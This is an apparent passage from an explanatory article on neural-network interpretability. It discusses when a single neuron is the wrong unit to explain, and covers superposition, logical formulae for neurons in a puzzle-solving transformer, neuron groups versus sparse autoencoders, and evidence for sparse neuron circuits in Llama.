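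**Intervention.** The swap that Huang and colleagues used can be adapted to ranges by replacing a neuron's in-range activation on one input with its out-of-range activation on another, while leaving the rest of the layer unchanged. If the formula describes what the network uses the neuron for, the output should change accordingly. Swapping activations between two inputs in the same range should have little effect, much as replacing activations with their cluster's average had little effect on the customer network. If both swaps change the output equally, the range's boundaries have little bearing on how the network uses the neuron.

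Accurately predicting activations from an explanation does not replace this test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues this about descriptions of a model's whole internal state. Several descriptions may allow equally good reconstructions of the state, yet only one may correctly predict what the model does when researchers change that state. The same applies to explanations of a single neuron. A formula that passes the first two tests but fails the third may still correctly describe which inputs put the activation in the range, but it is not a basis for deciding which neuron to edit.

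## When one neuron is the wrong unit to explain

A formula can correctly describe when a neuron is active without showing what the network uses the neuron for, because the network may use it only in combination with others. Suppose a layer has three neurons. Attribute A adds 1 to neurons 1 and 2, B adds 1 to neurons 1 and 3, and C adds 1 to neurons 2 and 3.

| Attributes present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
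|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The formula "A OR B" perfectly matches neuron 1's activations above zero, with an IoU of 1. Splitting these activations into ranges shows that an activation of 2 means "A AND B", and an activation of 1 means exactly one of the two. No choice of ranges can distinguish A alone from B alone, because both give neuron 1 the same activation. If all eight inputs are equally common, neuron 1's activation determines whether A is present for half of them and gives no information about A for the other half.

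The three neurons together always settle it:

A = (n₁ + n₂ − n₃) / 2

Two neurons are not always enough to determine whether A is present. For example, neurons 1 and 2 both have an activation of 1 when only A is present, and also when only B and C are present. A neuron in the next layer can compute A as a weighted sum of three neurons, so the network can use A even though no neuron in this layer represents A by itself.

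The next layer can compute C in the same way, as (n₂ + n₃ − n₁)/2. Setting neuron 1 to zero turns this into C + (A + B)/2, so an input with A and B but not C now gives the same result as an input with only C. Neuron 1's activation doesn't depend on C, but the network can't recognise C reliably without it, because it cancels what A and B add to the other two neurons. A formula for when neuron 1 is active would not reveal this role.

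In an early finding of this kind, Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that how selectively a neuron responds to one class is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. Neuron 1 is necessary for C without being selective for it, and the duplicate nitro-group neurons in the molecule network may be dispensable even though they are selective. Some selective neurons do matter, such as the one for cats' eyes that Ji and colleagues ablated.

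### More attributes than neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *superposition* for a layer that stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is like an attribute, except that people may have no name for it. The example is not yet a case of superposition because it spreads three attributes over three neurons, so one can solve for each attribute exactly. With four attributes, the three weighted sums would not contain enough information to solve for each one by linear arithmetic.

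Add an attribute D that adds 1 to all three neurons. When only D is present, the formula for A gives ½, so D looks like half an A. Elhage and colleagues call this *interference*. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, can filter it out:

A: ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − n₃ − 1)

D: ReLU(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2)

Each expression gives 1 when its own attribute occurs alone and 0 when one of the other three does. But if A and B occur together, the expression for D gives 2, which is a false alarm. The scheme works only if attributes rarely coincide. If they occur independently, two or more coincide in 0.06% of inputs when each is present in 1% of inputs, and in 69% when each is present in half. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner representations.

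Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such schemes in training. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When all the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear what carries over from these toy models to real networks.

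Activation ranges work well when one feature makes a neuron's activation positive and another makes it negative. A range above zero and a range below zero then separate the two features, unless both occur at once and cancel. This may be one reason why strongly negative activations in DenseNet-161 usually had their own specific formulae.

Ranges are less helpful for the pentagon. Suppose a neuron's activation measures how far the input lies along the direction of one of the five features. At full strength, this feature gives an activation of 1, its two neighbours give 0.31, and the other two give −0.81. If only one feature occurs at a time, an activation above 0.31 can come only from the first feature, so that range would have a clean explanation. But an activation of 0.3 could come from a neighbour or from a weak instance of the first feature, and no choice of range boundaries can separate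 the two.

However, a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when a network has more neurons than features. So a formula that mixes unrelated attributes doesn't show that the network had too few neurons for its features.

### A network that solves logical puzzles

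In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) studied a small transformer for which the relevant attributes are known exactly. They trained it on puzzles with five true-or-false variables and ten conditions of the form "x₁ is true OR x₂ is false". The network must decide whether any assignment of values meets all ten conditions, and it answers 99.76% of new puzzles correctly.

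The first of the network's two layers processes the conditions, and the second determines the answer. Only 34 of the second layer's 512 hidden neurons noticeably affect the answer, and all 34 push it towards "yes".

There are 32 possible assignments, such as TFFFF, in which only the first variable is true. Palumbo and colleagues use each assignment as an attribute: either it solves the puzzle or it doesn't. The activation range is everything above 0.5. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree with at most four end points, which amounts to a short formula with AND, OR and NOT. They also wrote a simpler formula that joins assignments only by OR. These are four of the neurons:

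| Neuron | Decision tree | OR only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | TFFFF | TFFFF OR TFTFF OR TTFFF |
| 150 | FTFTF AND NOT TTFFF | FTFTF |
| 416 | TTTFF | TFTFF OR TTTFF |
| 492 | TFTFT | TFTFF OR TFTFT OR TTTFT |

They tested the formulae in two ways. First, they checked whether the formulae predicted which of the 34 neurons were active. Then they replaced the neurons' activations with values based on the formulae and checked whether the network's answer changed. The percentages are upper limits of 95% confidence intervals:

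| | Decision trees | OR only |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 34 neurons predicted wrongly | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Answer changes when neurons predicted active are set to 2 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Answer changes when they are set to 0.5 | 24.9% | 13.5% |

The first test is strict because a single wrong neuron counts as a failure. If errors were independent, the trees would predict each neuron correctly about 99.4% of the time. But a given assignment solves only about 6% of random puzzles, so most neurons are probably inactive on most puzzles, and always predicting "inactive" would also be right most of the time.

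The OR-only formulae predict the neurons worse than the trees do but reproduce the network's answers better. This is because each of the 32 assignments appears in at least one OR-only formula in the published list, so at least one formula is true whenever the puzzle has a solution, and none is true otherwise. Together, the formulae solve every puzzle, so they disagree with the network only when the network makes a mistake, about 0.24% of the time.

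This makes the 0.3% very weak evidence about single neurons. An activation of about 2 in any one of the 34 neurons is enough for a "yes", so shuffling the formulae among the neurons would give nearly the same result. Only the first test, which compares each formula with its own neuron, would detect the shuffling.

The trees leave out two assignments, TFTFF and TTTFT. If a puzzle has no other solutions, the trees predict that all 34 neurons are inactive, and the answer becomes "no". This may account for much of the 1.3%. Yet the OR-only list has three neurons for each of these assignments, all with an average activation above 0.5 on the puzzles that assignment solves. The network probably recognises such puzzles from several moderate activations, none of them reliable enough to appear in a short tree.

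A "yes" may require moderate activations from several neurons. The rest of the network lowers the score for "yes" by up to 6, and each neuron raises it by at least 2.9 times its activation. Neuron 10 has an average activation of about 1.5 on puzzles that TFFFF solves. At the minimum weight of 2.9, this would add only about 4.4, so other neurons might have to make up the difference. If every active neuron had an activation of 0.5, a "yes" could take as many as five of them.

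The 24.9% probably exaggerates how often the answer depends on such sums, because 0.5 is the bottom of the range. Setting each active neuron to its average activation within the range would be a fairer test. But Palumbo and colleagues have more direct evidence that single neurons are unreliable. For every neuron and every assignment that usually activates it, they found a puzzle that the assignment solves but that activates the neuron too weakly. The network is still almost always right, because its answer depends on the total.

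Dividing the activations above 0.5 into several ranges would give a better estimate of how much each neuron adds. Predicting the answer would still require adding up the contributions of all 34 neurons.

### Features made of neuron groups

If the network uses combinations of neurons, researchers can try to find and explain those combinations. The most common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of those features.

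Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, use a simpler method. They record a layer's activations on many tokens as a table, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and split it into two smaller tables:

activations ≈ Z × Y

Each column of Z is a feature, a group of weighted neurons. Y lists the non-negative amount of each feature in each token. The method keeps only the 1% of neurons with the largest weights in each feature, or about 140 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

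The three-neuron example fits this form exactly. A is the group (1, 1, 0), B is (1, 0, 1) and C is (0, 1, 1), and Y lists which attributes each input has. But three groups of one neuron each would reproduce the activations just as well. A good reconstruction doesn't show that the groups are meaningful, so Shafran and colleagues added two further tests.

The first test checks whether a feature responds to its concept. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the texts in which it was strongest, then wrote five new sentences that fit the description and five that didn't. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between how closely activations match the feature on the fitting sentences and how closely they match it on the others. In Llama, the average score ranged from 0.48 to 2.99, depending on the layer. If the logarithm is natural, the match was about 1.6 to 20 times as close on the fitting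 sentences. The features scored about as well as those from published sparse autoencoders, and better than those from autoencoders with the same number of features trained on the same text.

The second test checks whether a feature affects what the model writes. Shafran and colleagues strengthened one feature at a time while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini then gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how well it expressed the concept and one for fluency. The neuron groups scored higher than the sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. They often matched or exceeded a method that uses labelled examples to compute the difference between the average activations on sentences with and without the concept.

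Shafran and colleagues give the comparison with autoencoders only in charts, but they tabulate their own method's combined scores for Llama:

| Layer | Concept and fluency combined, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.31 |
| 23 | 0.45 |
| 31 | 0.31 |

The groups steer better than the alternatives, but not well. Even the best layer's score is far from 2, although each feature's score is the best from several strengths and directions.

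The comparison also favours the groups in some ways. Shafran and colleagues found the groups in 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini had written about 20 chosen concepts. The published autoencoders have to cover text in general, and the test used 100 of their features, chosen at random. The autoencoders trained on the same 200 sentences had little data, and Shafran and colleagues report that training them was unstable. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the method as competitive on a small scale but notes that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited.

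Shafran and colleagues did not run single neurons through the same two tests. Their results show that groups can do better than autoencoders, but not that groups do better than single neurons, which is the most important comparison for deciding whether one neuron is the wrong unit.

Their experiment with weekdays comes closer to answering this. In GPT-2, the features for the seven days share a core of neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own. Shafran and colleagues strengthened each set of neurons and measured how the model's scores for the names of the days changed:

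| Neurons strengthened | Change for own day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's own | 2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday's own | 0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday's own | 2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday's own | 4.5 | −1.7 to 0.6 |
| Friday's own | 1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday's own | 2.4 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Sunday's own | 2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared core | – | 4.7 to 6.0 for all seven |

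The core neurons make every day more likely, and the others narrow the choice. Tuesday's neurons do this almost entirely by making the other days less likely. "Names a day of the week" might be a correct formula for each core neuron, but it wouldn't explain how the model predicts Tuesday.

### Evidence for single neurons

Some recent work supports using single neurons as the unit of explanation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) from Transluce and Stanford University looked for the smallest set of neurons that controls a behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B.

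Their main task is subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying two numbers: how much its activation changes when the subject changes from plural to singular, and how sensitive the model's preference is to that activation. They kept the neurons with the largest contributions and replaced all the others with their average activations. *Faithfulness* is the share of the original preference that survives:

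faithfulness = (preference with the chosen neurons − preference with none) / (preference with all − preference with none)

They also ran the reverse test, replacing the chosen neurons and keeping the rest, which should remove the preference. About 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons for each token came close to a perfect result on both tests. It took about as many sparse autoencoder features to do equally well.

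The result depends on which numbers count as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside each layer, immediately after the activation function. Using the output of that same part of the layer instead required about 100 times as many units. Elhage and colleagues had given a reason to expect such a difference. An activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. No such function acts on the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer in a transformer, so one could mix its entries and undo the mixing in the next weights without changing the model's behavior.

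This matters for the studies of language models that used single entries of such lists. Haider and colleagues did so when they linked neuron 1525 to technology news. Bolukbasi and colleagues did too, and found BERT's neurons no easier to interpret than random directions, unlike the neurons of AlexNet, where an activation function acts on each one. The BERT results are therefore weaker evidence against explaining single neurons in general than they first seem.

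Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons that made a large contribution and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state.

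One neuron, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", had a large effect by itself. Arora and colleagues could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions by changing only this neuron's activation. Huang and colleagues had found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. The two studies used different models and ways of changing activations, but the new result shows that one neuron can sometimes determine the answer.

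These results support using neurons as units for tracing causes, which is a weaker claim than saying each neuron has one meaning. A neuron may represent whether the subject is singular or plural in these sentences and something unrelated in other texts. We can also infer little about the other 234 neurons from these 23, because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 for their clear descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and recommend grouping them.

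Training can make single neurons easier to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained so that most of their weights are zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. The parts of these models that perform simple tasks often contain neurons that match natural concepts. As with the pruned customer network, having few connections makes it possible to follow what each neuron does. However, making the weights sparser lowers the model's capability.

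### What a single-neuron formula can still answer

Even if the network uses a neuron only as part of a group, some of the neuron's activation ranges may be informative by themselves. In the three-neuron example, an activation of 0 in neuron 1 rules out both A and B, and an activation of 2 confirms both.

Formulae are especially useful for neurons right before the output. Each of these neurons contributes its activation times a weight, and the contributions add up, so one can explain them one at a time. Neuron 870 in the sentence model, with its shortcut towards contradiction, is an example. Separate explanations are much less useful for neurons in earlier layers, because later neurons may combine their activations in ways that cancel, as neuron 1 does for C.

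Someone who wants to edit a neuron can use its formula as a partial list of side effects. The formula "A OR B" correctly shows that removing neuron 1 to suppress A will also affect B. It omits the effect on C, so one has to test the edit on inputs with attributes that aren't in the formula.

Single neurons' formulae are a poor basis for concluding that a network lacks an attribute. None of the three neurons has "A" as its best formula, but the layer as a whole is enough to identify A. To check for this in a real layer, one could train a simple classifier to predict the attribute from the best single neuron and another to predict it from the whole layer. In the example, one can guess A correctly for 75% of inputs from neuron 1 alone and for every input from all three neurons. A gap like this means that the attribute is spread over several neurons.

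One can then explain the combination instead of the neuron. The search for a formula needs only one number per input, such as (n₁ + n₂ − n₃)/2. For values above ½, the search would find the formula "A" with an IoU of 1. But Palumbo and colleagues note that such a classifier's success in predicting an attribute doesn't show that the network uses it.
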